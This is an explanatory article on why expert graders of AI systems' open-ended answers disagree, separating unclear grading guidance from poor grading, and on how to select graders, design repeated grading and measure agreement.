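# Disagreement between expert graders: telling unclear guidance from poor grading

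## Why several experts are asked to grade the same answer

Developers, researchers and government institutes often test an AI system by asking it questions and grading its answers. A short program can grade multiple-choice answers, but much of what people ask these systems is open-ended, with many possible good answers. A person has to grade those, usually an expert if the subject is specialised. Two experts often give the same answer different grades. Statisticians have long measured how closely graders agree, which they call inter-rater reliability. Finding out why graders disagree is a separate task, and it matters because the fix depends on the cause.

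A small invented case shows the parts. The owner of a houseplant asks why its leaves are turning yellow and what to do about it. Whoever wrote the question also wrote these instructions for marking:

> An answer is *correct* if it names overwatering as the likely cause and tells the owner to let the soil dry out before watering again. It is *partially correct* if it does only one of these, and *incorrect* if it does neither.

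An AI system replies, "You are probably giving it too much water. Hold off for a week or two." This reply is the *answer*, and a person who marks it is a *grader*. The instructions for marking it are the *grading guidance*, which many researchers call a rubric. This guidance has two *criteria*, the cause and the advice, which a grader can mark separately. An *autograder* is a language model that does the grader's job, with the question, the guidance and the answer in its prompt.

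Two gardeners could grade this answer differently without either making an obvious mistake. One might mark it correct because a pot left alone for a fortnight will dry out. The other might mark it partially correct because it doesn't mention soil.

### What expert marks are for

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that a test needs a judge when no mathematical formula defines the criteria and nobody has labelled the data in advance. The houseplant question needs a judge because no list could hold every wording that deserves full marks. The same is true of harder material, such as legal writing. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) calls an answer "open-text" when the candidate writes free prose and no answer key can list every acceptable text. Comparing the wording with a model answer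 doesn't work well either. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated at only .13 to .21 with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share.

Experts are slow and expensive, so few testers have them grade every answer. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, September 2024) describes the approach of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Institute asks a system hundreds of open-ended questions, gets answers mostly 100 to 400 words long, and leaves most of the grading to an autograder. Experts grade a smaller sample, and staff adjust the autograder until its grades track the experts'. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar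 family of models, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each set of questions and staff check the autograder again.

They measure the match with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. They typically see .75 to .90 for finished question sets. They also compare the share of answers that the experts and the autograder mark correct. Autograders need this checking because some researchers have found biases in them. Those listed in AISI's *LLM judges on trial* include a preference for longer answers and for answers from the autograder's own family of models.

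An expert's mark records how good one answer is and also serves as the standard for an autograder that may mark thousands more. If the expert has misread a criterion, a well-tuned autograder will reproduce the misreading, and its high alpha will make it look accurate.

### What one grader's marks cannot reveal

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that human experts, too, can introduce inaccuracies and biases. It is difficult to assess how well an expert grades, and often somebody has to check the grades and explanations by hand. They look for graders who know as much about the subject as possible, typically people with PhDs in it. They also suggest having several experts grade the same answers multiple times, because "disagreement can demonstrate either poor grading guidance or poor performance from a grader", though they don't say how to tell which is the cause.

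A single set of marks can't reveal whether the guidance is unclear or the grading is poor. Suppose only the second gardener had graded the houseplant answer. The record would show "partially correct", which could equally mean that the answer was mediocre, the instruction about soil was vague or the gardener was harsh. Grading more answers wouldn't help, because a gardener who was just as harsh on a hundred of them would make the AI system look worse than it is. Asking the gardener to grade the same answers twice would catch carelessness, because careless marks change from one day to the next, but a gardener who reads the soil criterion literally will do so both times. Revealing that literal reading takes another gardener, who works from the same guidance without seeing the first one's marks.

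In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Thai bar examination, three trained examiners marked essay answers to three legal questions on a scale of 0 to 10. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question, so those marks could not show whether the examiners interpreted the grading guidance differently. All three also marked a subset of 15 answers. Alpha, which measures their agreement, was .75 for the ten answers to two of the questions, but −.34 for the five answers to the third, which is less agreement than chance would produce. Three of those five answers reached the right conclusion but left out the section of the statute that decides the matter, and the official grading regulation has no rule for that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2, while the other two gave them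 6 to 8.

The strict examiner had marked broadly in line with the others elsewhere, so general harshness is a poor explanation. The gap in the regulation is a much better one, though the evidence is limited to five answers to one question. Marks from any one of the three examiners alone would have given no sign of a problem.

Large differences between graders are not peculiar to Thailand. In a German mock exam that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 scripts with a model solution in hand but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for a script lay 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale that runs from 0 to 18. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grade had a reliability of .58, and the mean of all 17 had a reliability of .96. (Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation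 in marks that comes from the essays and not from the people marking them.) The jump is about what the textbook formula predicts. If one grader has reliability $r$, the mean of $k$ graders has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

which for $k=17$ and $r=.58$ comes to .96.

The formula works because the professors' separate errors tend to cancel. An error that all 17 share does not cancel, and comparing their marks will not expose it. Agreement therefore never proves that the marks are right. If the houseplant guidance were wrong about the usual cause of yellow leaves, every careful grader would mark good answers down, and they would agree perfectly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical tasks, likewise notes that the agreement figures for its own expert panel describe how consistent the reviewers are, and that checking whether a shared judgement is correct requires other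 evidence.

Mathematics offers some clear examples of missed errors, because a later reader can point to the faulty step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that each of eleven preprints from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, contained a nontrivial mistake. The company's internal reviewers had missed the mistakes, which experts later confirmed, but the main conclusions still held. The paper also describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve independent rounds of checking by AI models found no error in the draft, although it contained one. Agreement among human experts would not rule out an error either.

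### Four causes, four repairs

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen name two causes of disagreement, the guidance and the grader. Researchers who study annotators, the people who label text for training and testing language models, generally list more. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, traced disputes over whether one sentence follows from another to uncertainty in the sentences, gaps in the instructions, or the annotators' habits. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic comments online, adds true randomness to a similar list. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) compares earlier schemes, including one that separates sloppy work from honest subjectivity. For expert grading, it makes sense to count four causes because each needs a different response. The fault may lie in the guidance, in a grader, or in the question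 or answer, or the experts may differ for defensible reasons without anyone being at fault.

Poor guidance leaves competent graders to fill gaps themselves, as the Thai examiners had to. The houseplant guidance has such a gap, since nobody decided whether advice with the same effect as "let the soil dry out" earns the mark. The Institute's sample autograder prompt includes an instruction not to bring in anything from outside the guidance and another not to be pedantic about exact words, so the two gardeners could each cite a different instruction.

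Guidance can also have a gap when each criterion is clear on its own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the example of two competing answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" The pass-or-fail criteria conflict, and there is no rule for weighing them against each other, so either answer can win. Even if two graders picked the same winner, the rubric would not justify their choice. In all these cases, the solution is to rewrite the guidance. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) classifies underspecified instructions as design flaws that clearer wording can often fix, unlike ambiguity in the material itself.

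A grader is at fault when the guidance is clear enough and the grader misapplies it, overlooks something, or marks everything too low. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants marked the same students' proofs, and where their marks differed, one of them had often missed an error. A language model that marked the same proofs often found the error but gave a lower mark than the assistants did, probably because the rubric left some room over whether an error was "major" or "minor". A tighter definition of "major" might well bring the model's marks into line, but it wouldn't help an assistant who never saw the error. That assistant needs to be retrained or, if that fails, replaced.

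In practice, these two causes are hard to separate. For *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), two researchers independently regraded the same ten chat-based exams. They disagreed partly over whether to average the marks for the portions of an exam or let the weakest portion set the grade. Recomputing the grades by one consistent rule halved the disagreement. The rest came from how strictly each researcher credited knowledge that nobody had prompted the student for. The first half could as easily be a grader's mistake as a fault in the guidance, because the stated policy was already to let the weakest portion set the grade. A sentence in the guidance about unprompted knowledge might have removed much of the second half. The stricter researcher had also developed the rubrics, and may have been applying intentions that were never written down.

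Sometimes competent graders disagree because the question is flawed, and then somebody should fix the question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give the example of guidance that requires at least two of five listed items. The question then has to ask for two. If it doesn't, a grader who sees an answer with one excellent item has to choose between following the guidance exactly and being fair to the respondent. The houseplant question has a different flaw. It gives neither the species nor the season, so two gardeners who picture different plants may expect different advice.

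Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that even one grader may find two marks reasonable when context is missing or a definition is incomplete, and that a form that accepts only one mark hides this. A borderline answer can have the same effect even when the question is sound. Mathematicians who graded AI-written proofs in 2026 counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, and Scientific American reported that some proofs fell right at that threshold. Following Guerdan and colleagues, testers can let graders select every mark they consider reasonable, which at least records the doubt, since the answer itself can't be changed.

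The remaining differences are defensible. Two experts may understand the question, the guidance and the answer equally well and still weigh the merits differently, because they trained or practise differently. German examination law accepts this. Nagl explains that each examiner sets their own standards for a task and must apply them alike to every script, but the law does not require examiners to share one scheme. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink note in *Long-Form Tasks*, another of the Institute's reports, that an expert choosing among published laboratory methods will be guided by personal experience, cost and the equipment to hand, so such experts are unlikely always to rate a proposed method alike. Guidance that forces them to a single mark would raise agreement but lose information about the profession, and retraining a grader to abandon a sound opinion would be worse. The spread of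 opinion should be reported instead, for instance that two of three experts thought an answer correct and one did not.

The Thai examiners' disagreement fits partly under the first cause and partly under the last. Both of their readings were coherent, which makes the split look like a difference of professional opinion, but the Bar Council could settle it by adding one sentence to the regulation. Until it does, averaging the marks is a poor solution, because marks of 1, 7 and 7 have a mean of 5, which none of the three examiners would have given.

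## Choosing graders and what a doctorate in the subject adds

Choosing graders who know the subject makes it easier to trace a disagreement to its cause, because ignorance of the subject becomes an unlikely one. Suppose that laypeople grade a batch of answers and disagree 100 times: 40 times because one of them didn't know the subject, 30 times because the guidance was unclear, and 30 times for other reasons. Now suppose that experts using the same guidance disagree out of ignorance only 10 times, and otherwise just as often as the laypeople. They disagree 70 times in all, and unclear guidance accounts for 43% of the disagreements instead of 30%.

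Real experts would also differ from laypeople in other ways. For example, they know more alternative methods, so they may well have more defensible differences of opinion. But the argument gives a reason to hire people with PhDs, as the UK AI Security Institute typically does, beyond the hope that they will grade more accurately. How strong that reason is depends on how much ignorance a doctorate removes.

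### Four things a grader can bring

A grader who knows the subject can recognise a valid answer that the guidance does not cover. An AI system asked about the yellowing houseplant might reply that the roots have probably rotted, and that the owner should cut away the soft ones and repot the plant in fresh, dry compost. The reply doesn't mention watering, but a gardener knows that too much water is the usual cause of rotten roots.

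Spotting an error in a fluent answer is a separate ability. A reply could meet both criteria in the houseplant guidance and still recommend a strong dose of fertiliser, which can burn damaged roots. A grader who checks only the criteria will give it full marks. To catch the error, a grader has to know about fertiliser and read the confident parts of an answer with suspicion.

Graders also need practice applying someone else's written guidance to many answers, and they need to grade the eightieth answer as carefully as the first.

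A PhD in the right subject is good evidence that a grader knows the material. It is weaker evidence that they will spot errors, since doctoral students spend years checking claims in their field but reviewers with graduate training still miss mistakes. It is very little evidence of grading experience, because people can finish a doctorate without ever grading to someone else's guidance. Finishing a thesis also takes persistence, but someone who persists with their own project may not be as careful during an afternoon of repetitive grading.

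### What exam boards know about their graders

Exam boards need thousands of graders, so they have studied whom to hire for decades. Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, had 42 people grade the same answers to 23 questions from an international biology exam for pupils at the end of compulsory schooling. Everyone practised on sample answers first and used the exam's own guidance. Experienced examiners gave the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time, biology teachers 92%, biology graduates 89%, graduates in other subjects 88%, and people without a degree 87%.

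All five groups graded the 13 questions that required only simple matching almost perfectly. The differences in accuracy between groups came from the other ten, where graders had to weigh up what the candidate had written. In the statistical models, a grader's highest level of education in any subject predicted accuracy best. Education in a relevant subject came second, ahead of experience in teaching or marking. Suto and Nádas think the most likely explanation is that grading well depends on following instructions and reading the guidance as its author intended, which graduates in general may be good at.

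The ranking is uncertain because each group had only seven to nine members and the experienced examiners also tended to be better educated. But the one-point gap between biology graduates and other graduates suggests that subject knowledge adds little when the material is elementary and the guidance is detailed.

The closest thing to a test of whether a doctorate in the subject helps is a 1980 American study, described in the exam board AQA's research review *Can we predict who will be a reliable marker?* (2006). Professors of English and professors of other subjects graded the same English essays. The English professors were slightly more reliable, but the choice of essay question made a bigger difference than the choice of professor. This is weak evidence about specialised subjects, because a chemistry professor reads and writes prose every day, while an English professor may never have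 seen a chemical synthesis.

Practice seems to improve consistency more than accuracy. In Meadows and Billington's *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (2010), 97 examiners, 81 trainee teachers, 99 undergraduates in English and 82 in other subjects graded 199 partial scripts from a school English exam. The groups were equally accurate overall, but the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates, though some undergraduates graded as well as the best examiners. Consistency matters because, as AQA points out, an exam board can adjust marks from a grader who is always harsh but not from one who is harsh at random.

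The benefit of experience may also be overstated. Boards rehire reliable graders and drop poor ones, so those with long service would look better even if nobody improved on the job. The evidence for training is stronger. In a 1992 study in the same review, trained graders of English as a foreign language were more reliable than untrained ones, and professional teachers did not differ significantly from laypeople. In a 1998 study of admission essays, graders without the usual credentials improved markedly once trained, and several had been as accurate as the experienced graders even before training.

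### Experts and non-experts grading AI answers

School exams are a long way from the questions that testers put to advanced AI systems. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a closer case in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, which compared autograders with people who lacked expertise. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 AI-written answers about specialised laboratory biology, using the same itemised guidance as three doctoral-level biologists, whose average marks served as the standard. The assistants' marks were off by 0.187 of the full scale on average, while those of an autograder based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, were off by 0.120.

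In a second comparison, on school essays, three administrative assistants who had completed a short training module differed from expert essay graders' marks by 0.159, while the autograder differed by 0.134. Dev and colleagues call their human trial a small, preliminary pilot. In their strictest analysis, which allows for differences between individual graders, the gap on the essays was 0.030 and statistically significant. The gap on the biology answers shrank to 0.015 and was not significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect gaps below about 0.08.

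These figures don't show how much a doctorate adds, because they don't include how far each biologist's marks were from the average of the other two. If that distance were 0.15, most of the assistants' 0.187 would be ordinary disagreement that a PhD does not remove. If it were 0.05, most of the 0.187 would reflect missing knowledge. The figures do help in deciding whether to hire cheaper graders. The assistants cost $240 each for the biology answers and the autograder about 16 cents, and Dev and colleagues recommend using good autograders to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. Any human graders who are still hired should therefore bring something the autograder lacks.

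Seniority within a profession is another possible stand-in for expertise. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese medical test with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case and had two groups of physicians independently grade the same AI answers. The first group had 90 members, including 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the second had 45, all attending physicians or more senior. Matching the two groups' grades gave 82,500 pairs of decisions, covering 11 AI systems' answers to 250 cases each.

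The junior group marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the senior group 54.3%, so neither was much stricter than the other. They agreed less closely on individual criteria. Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well two sets of decisions match on "met" and on "not met". It ranged from .706 to .837 depending on which system had written the answers, and the mean was .772. Because each group marked about half the criteria as met, that mean corresponds to roughly 77 matching decisions in every 100, compared with about 50 by chance.

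Comparing residents with attending physicians can't show that the residents' inexperience explains the other 23, because two residents, or two attending physicians, might disagree just as often. The answers being graded also seem to have mattered. Agreement was poor on about 6% of cases for the three systems with the highest agreement, and on 28% or more for the two with the lowest. The difficult answers were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. However, different physicians graded different systems' answers, so some of the difference may come from the graders.

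### Whether good guidance makes expertise unnecessary

Perhaps any competent reader can apply guidance that is explicit enough. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, makes this case for autograders. Lin had two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the autograders explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the score of one model's answers by 0.143 of full marks, but changed the marks either model gave by at most 0.006. Larger, more expensive models gave almost the same marks as cheap ones.

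The Chinese medical data support the same conclusion. A small language model that Zheng and colleagues had not trained on any physicians' decisions matched the two groups at .782 and .771, about as well as the groups matched each other.

These are strong results for answers that the guidance covers, but there are three reasons not to extend them to answers it doesn't cover. The first is that the 0.2% measures only how much harsher or more lenient one autograder is than another across all answers. If an autograder misjudged a single unusual answer because it lacked some knowledge, the error would show up in the remaining 4.3%, which is about twenty times as large and is the part of the variance tied to particular pairings of answer and grader.

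All six graders also came from only two families of models, so they may share blind spots, and people with different training would probably vary more. No human examiner graded the answers, and Lin says explicitly that the results therefore don't show how well the graders would agree with one.

The most telling evidence comes from Lin's follow-up, in which the same autograders regraded answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was .880 with the full guidance and .888 when Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to .628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The autograders could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves. On questions where they could check answers only against the official one, the spread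 of scores shrank to about a third. Reasoning effort also began to matter again, which Lin attributes to the graders having to answer the questions themselves.

A grader who meets a valid answer that the guidance does not cover is in a similar or worse position, because the guidance now points towards the wrong mark. Exam questions seldom cause this problem because the people who wrote the exam used their expertise to work out in advance what a good answer contains. Nobody can do that for every good answer to an open-ended question about laboratory work.

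Testers can also waste the expertise they have paid for. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen tell their autograder to bring in nothing from outside the guidance. Human experts who have to follow the same rule can't use their knowledge to credit an answer the guidance doesn't cover. Testers can avoid this by having the experts mark strictly by the guidance and separately flag any answer they believe deserves a different mark. The marks then remain comparable with the autograder's, and the flags record the experts' own judgment.

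### How closely the degree should match the questions

In school science, a broad match between the grader's subject and the question's seems to be enough. The exam board AQA monitors its graders with "seeds", which are answers that senior examiners have already marked, mixed into a grader's normal work. *Who should mark our science exams?* (Pointer, 2014) compared biologists, chemists and physicists on the 125 seeds that were hardest to mark. The biologists had about a 93% chance of marking an answer of average difficulty correctly, whichever of the three sciences it came from. Results for the chemists and physicists varied more, but not by enough to show a real difference.

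A narrow specialism may even be a disadvantage. Whitehouse (2014), in *Who is the specialist?*, analysed the work of 53 examiners on an English literature exam with a choice of set texts. Those whose own schools or colleges taught a wider range of the texts graded more reliably. In medicine, researchers looked for a benefit from matching physicians to their specialty and found none.

Any physicist knows some school biology, but on advanced questions even a doctorate in the subject may not be enough. A biologist with a PhD in ecology, for example, may know little more than a layperson about why a protein purification failed. A sensible test is whether the grader could recognise a good answer that differs from the one in the guidance. Most people with a doctorate in the field could do this for a question about a general principle. If the question is about the details of a technique, the grader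 should have used that technique, and someone with a less prestigious qualification and years of practice in it may be a better choice than someone with a PhD who lacks that experience.

If testers hire only close specialists, the graders may have learned the same habits from the same few laboratories, and the errors they share won't show up as disagreement. Including someone from a neighbouring field helps, provided testers record each grader's background. In one study that AQA reviewed, language teachers and people from the tourist industry assessed the spoken Japanese of Australian tour guides. The two groups were about equally strict overall, but the teachers were harsher on grammar and the industry assessors on pronunciation. Without a record of the assessors' backgrounds, testers could easily mistake that pattern for a fault in the grammar criterion.

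### Selecting graders with a trial set

Since credentials predict so little about an individual, testers should have candidates do some trial grading before hiring them. Queensland once recruited graders for a statewide school test this way. According to another report from AQA (2006), applicants didn't have to show subject knowledge but did have to perform satisfactorily on recruitment tasks. For specialised questions, it makes sense to require both, using the doctorate to shortlist candidates and the trial to choose among them.

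Two or three specialists who won't be grading should first mark the trial answers independently and drop any they can't agree on. Otherwise the trial will screen out people who read the guidance differently from its author, and the remaining graders will agree with each other while the fault in the guidance goes unnoticed. Whoever wrote the guidance shouldn't be a grader either, because they know what they meant and can miss places where the wording is unclear.

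A trial of 24 answers could look like this:

| Answers in the trial | Number | What they test |
|---|---:|---|
| Routine answers that the guidance plainly covers | 8 | Skill in applying the guidance |
| Valid answers that the guidance did not foresee | 5 | Knowledge of the subject |
| Fluent answers with one planted error | 5 | Eye for errors |
| Earlier answers repeated without notice | 6 | Care |

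This would take two hours at the pace of RAND's research assistants, who spent about five minutes on each answer. Candidates should flag valid answers that the guidance's writers did not foresee, whatever mark the guidance requires.

Suto and Nádas used a procedure that is a good model for the trial. Their graders practised on five answers to each question, then marked ten more as a test. Anyone who fell short of the agreed accuracy marked another ten. The practice round keeps testers from rejecting people who are merely new to grading, and the second test makes up for the small size of the first. Suppose a candidate fails by missing two or more of the five planted errors. Someone who normally catches 80% of such errors would fail one trial about 26% of the time, but two in a row only 7% of the time. Someone who catches 40% would still fail both 83% of the time.

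For the repeated answers there is a measure that doesn't require anyone to know the correct marks. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert judge must do two things: distinguish between different cases and treat similar cases alike. Their index combines the two:

$$\text{CWS}=\frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

One way to calculate the index is to divide the variance of a grader's average marks for different answers by the average variance between repeated marks for the same answer. Suppose two candidates each grade four answers twice, on a scale of 0 to 10. The first gives them 2 and 3, 5 and 5, 7 and 6, and 9 and 9. The second gives them 5 and 6, 6 and 5, 5 and 5, and 6 and 6. The candidates are equally inconsistent, with an average variance of 0.25. But the first candidate's averages have a variance of 7.42 and the second's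 only 0.17, so the index is about 30 for the first and 0.7 for the second. If the four answers really differ in quality, the second candidate is barely distinguishing between them.

Lin found the same problem with autograders. Judged by consistency alone, the autograders would have appeared to grade best on six questions for which the exam boards had published no criteria. Their repeat marks agreed most closely on those questions because they gave nearly every answer much the same mark.

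A high index is not enough either, and Weiss and Shanteau offer it only as a partial definition of expertise. A grader who always rewards length would score high, because they would discriminate sharply between answers and repeat the same marks perfectly. With few repeats, a candidate may show no inconsistency, which makes the ratio infinite, so it is better to look at discrimination and inconsistency separately. Evidence that a candidate is responding to the right things has to come from the planted errors and unforeseen answers. If most of the otherwise strong candidates fail on the same answer, testers should re-examine that answer and the guidance before rejecting anyone.

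## Setting up repeated grading and measuring agreement

Once testers have chosen their graders, they have to decide who grades which answers. That plan limits what they can learn from the marks. For example, they can't measure whether a grader is consistent unless that grader sees the same answer at least twice. Expert marks are expensive, so it helps testers to know what they can learn from each extra mark.

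### Which answers to grade more than once

Hallgren (2012) explains in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* that raters can all rate everything in a study, or they can all rate the same subset and divide up the rest. The second option takes less work, and if testers pick the subset at random, agreement on it is a fair estimate of agreement on the rest. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of a tool for revising essays, two English tutors checked an autograder's scores on 96 essays. Both graded the same 24 and they split the other 72, so each graded 60 essays instead of 96.

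How much repeated grading testers can afford depends mostly on how long one review takes. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems for OpenAI on work tasks from 44 occupations. A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, or $86 at median wages. Each AI system did every task three times and three graders reviewed each result, so the 220 tasks required 1,980 comparisons per system, or about $170,000 at $86 each. This figure is rough because graders were probably quicker when they saw a task again, and experts this experienced usually cost more than the median wage.

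The UK AI Security Institute's answers are much shorter, and it usually has experts grade 50 per question set for a new system. At five minutes an answer, the pace of RAND's research assistants, three experts could all grade the same 50 in a combined 12.5 hours. Reviewing 50 GDPval results three times each would take about 270 hours and cost $12,900. It therefore makes sense to have several experts grade the whole sample when answers are short, but testers may only be able to afford this for a subset when each review takes hours.

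Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of agreement. If two graders agree on 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 67% to 89%. A random sample of 50 may also contain few answers that expose faults in the guidance. To look for such faults, testers can add a second batch of answers they expect to be hard to grade, such as borderline ones. They should leave the marks from this batch out of the agreement figure, because answers chosen for difficulty will make agreement look lower than it is.

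### How many graders for each answer

Two graders can show that a mark is in dispute, but not which of them is the outlier, because each differs from the other by the same amount. Comparing three graders can show whether one is repeatedly in the minority.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators had an exact agreement of .62 on whether messages were stigmatising. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them and agreement fell to .39. Comparing the annotators in pairs showed that the newcomer agreed with each of the other two only slightly more often than chance. The newcomer also labelled 67% of the messages as stigmatising, compared with 30% and 25% for the others.

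The majority can be wrong. Two graders who have already worked through a round together may share a habit that isn't in the guidance, while a new grader follows the guidance as written. Being in the minority occasionally is weak evidence of poor grading. If three equally careful graders mark answers pass or fail and split on 20 of them, each should be the odd one out about seven times. If one grader is the odd one out 15 times, both their grading and the guidance they were reading deserve a closer look.

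Testers who plan to use the average mark may need more than three graders. The textbook formula for the reliability of an average, which gave .96 for the 17 law professors, also works in reverse. If one grader has reliability $r$ and the average should reach .75, the number of graders has to be at least

$$k=\frac{3(1-r)}{r},$$

rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, uses this rule. Its researchers first have people rate 30 drawings to estimate $r$, and then collect as many ratings per drawing as the formula requires, up to 25. In an earlier collection of drawings that they examined, $r$ was .39 for creativity, which calls for five graders. The law professors' .58 would call for three.

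Adding questions can also raise reliability. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates that a writing exam needs at least four prompts of each type to reach its reliability target with one human grader, but only two with two graders. Both plans require the same amount of grading, four marks per candidate for each prompt type, but only the plan with two graders can reveal disagreement between them.

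Three graders per answer is therefore a sensible default for tracing disagreement. There is also a statistical reason to use three. In *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022) write that estimating reliability requires at least two graders, but an accurate estimate takes at least three.

### Independence and blinding

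Agreement is only informative if the graders marked separately. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, two orthopaedic surgeons graded AI answers about patients who might have a serious condition. The researchers removed identifying labels, gave every answer a code and shuffled the order. The surgeons marked alone and then discussed their differences, with a third reviewer available if they couldn't agree. The researchers calculated reliability from the marks given before the discussion. Marks given afterwards would have shown near-perfect agreement even if the surgeons had first differed widely.

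Giving each grader the answers in a different order is better still. Graders tire, and some grow stricter or more lenient as they go. If they all reach the same answers last, they may make the same mistakes on those answers, and their marks will agree despite being wrong. Graders also shouldn't know which answers their colleagues are marking, or they may take more care over those than over the rest.

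Removing an AI system's name may not hide which system produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from file names but didn't change the work itself, and some of it still contained clues. OpenAI's systems often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Rewriting the answers would remove such clues, but then the experts would be grading something the system didn't write. An easier alternative is to ask graders to guess the source after each mark. If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they often guess right, testers can check whether their marks depend on which system they thought produced the work.

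### Overlap between graders

In large projects, only some of the graders can grade each answer, so testers also have to decide which graders share answers. Suppose six gardeners grade 60 answers about houseplants, with two grading each answer. The simplest plan is to form three fixed pairs and give each pair 20 answers. If Ana and Ben pass 80% of theirs while Chloe and Dev pass 60%, testers can't tell whether Chloe and Dev are stricter or had worse answers. Assigning answers at random makes a big difference in quality between the pairs' answers less likely, but it could still happen with 20 answers per pair.

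Rotating the partners solves this. Six gardeners can form 15 pairs, so if every pair occurs equally often, each pair shares four answers. That is too few to judge how well any one pair agrees. If three gardeners grade each answer, every pair shares 12. This takes 50% more grading but gives three times as many comparisons, because three marks on an answer form three pairs.

Ten Hove and colleagues call a design complete when every grader grades every answer, incomplete when the graders vary between answers but overlap, and nested when each answer has its own separate set of graders. In a nested design, nobody can separate a grader's severity from that grader's reaction to the particular answer. Incomplete designs avoid this problem with a reasonable amount of grading. In one study they describe, eight researchers coded children's drawings, with three coding each drawing. The *iRULER* plan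 is a simple alternative in which everyone grades a common batch and each remaining answer goes to one grader. All the graders can be compared directly, but only on the common batch.

When everyone grades everything, a strict grader lowers every AI system's marks equally, so the ranking of the systems doesn't change. In an incomplete design, each answer goes to only some of the graders, and a system whose answers happen to go to strict graders will look worse than it is. Testers who use the marks to rank systems should therefore spread each system's answers evenly over the graders.

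They should also store a grader identifier with every mark. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studies how many graders and items a reliable comparison needs, and reports that public datasets often omit these identifiers. Without them, the records may not show whether a disagreement came from a strict grader or a vague criterion.

### Hidden repeats

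Suppose each grader grades each answer once in a complete design. Ana is no stricter than the others overall, but she fails one answer that they all pass. She may hold a steady view about that answer, or she may have misread it. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that these two possibilities can't be separated without a second mark from Ana on the same answer.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeated grading takes extra time and money, and proposes a measure based on transitivity instead. Someone who ranks answer A above B, and B above C, should also rank A above C. Testers can look for contradictions in these rankings without repeating anything if their graders compare answers, but graders who mark answers one at a time still have to see some of them twice.

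In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were in form, in meaning and overall. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and also rated pairs of identical responses, which were included to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. The raters were highly consistent with themselves but agreed much less with each other, with an alpha of .61 for form, .37 for overall similarity and .33 for meaning. Carelessness therefore can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The raters apparently had different but stable ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning. Repeated ratings can't show whether a better definition would have increased agreement.

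How often graders contradict themselves also helps show how much of their disagreement with each other could come from random slips. Suppose that two graders hold the same view of every answer, but each slips at random on 10% of pass-or-fail marks. Each will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated answers ($2\times0.1\times0.9$), and slips alone will make them disagree with each other on 18% of shared answers. If they disagree on 30% but still slip at the same rate, slips can't explain all of the disagreement, and they hold different views on about 19% of the answers.

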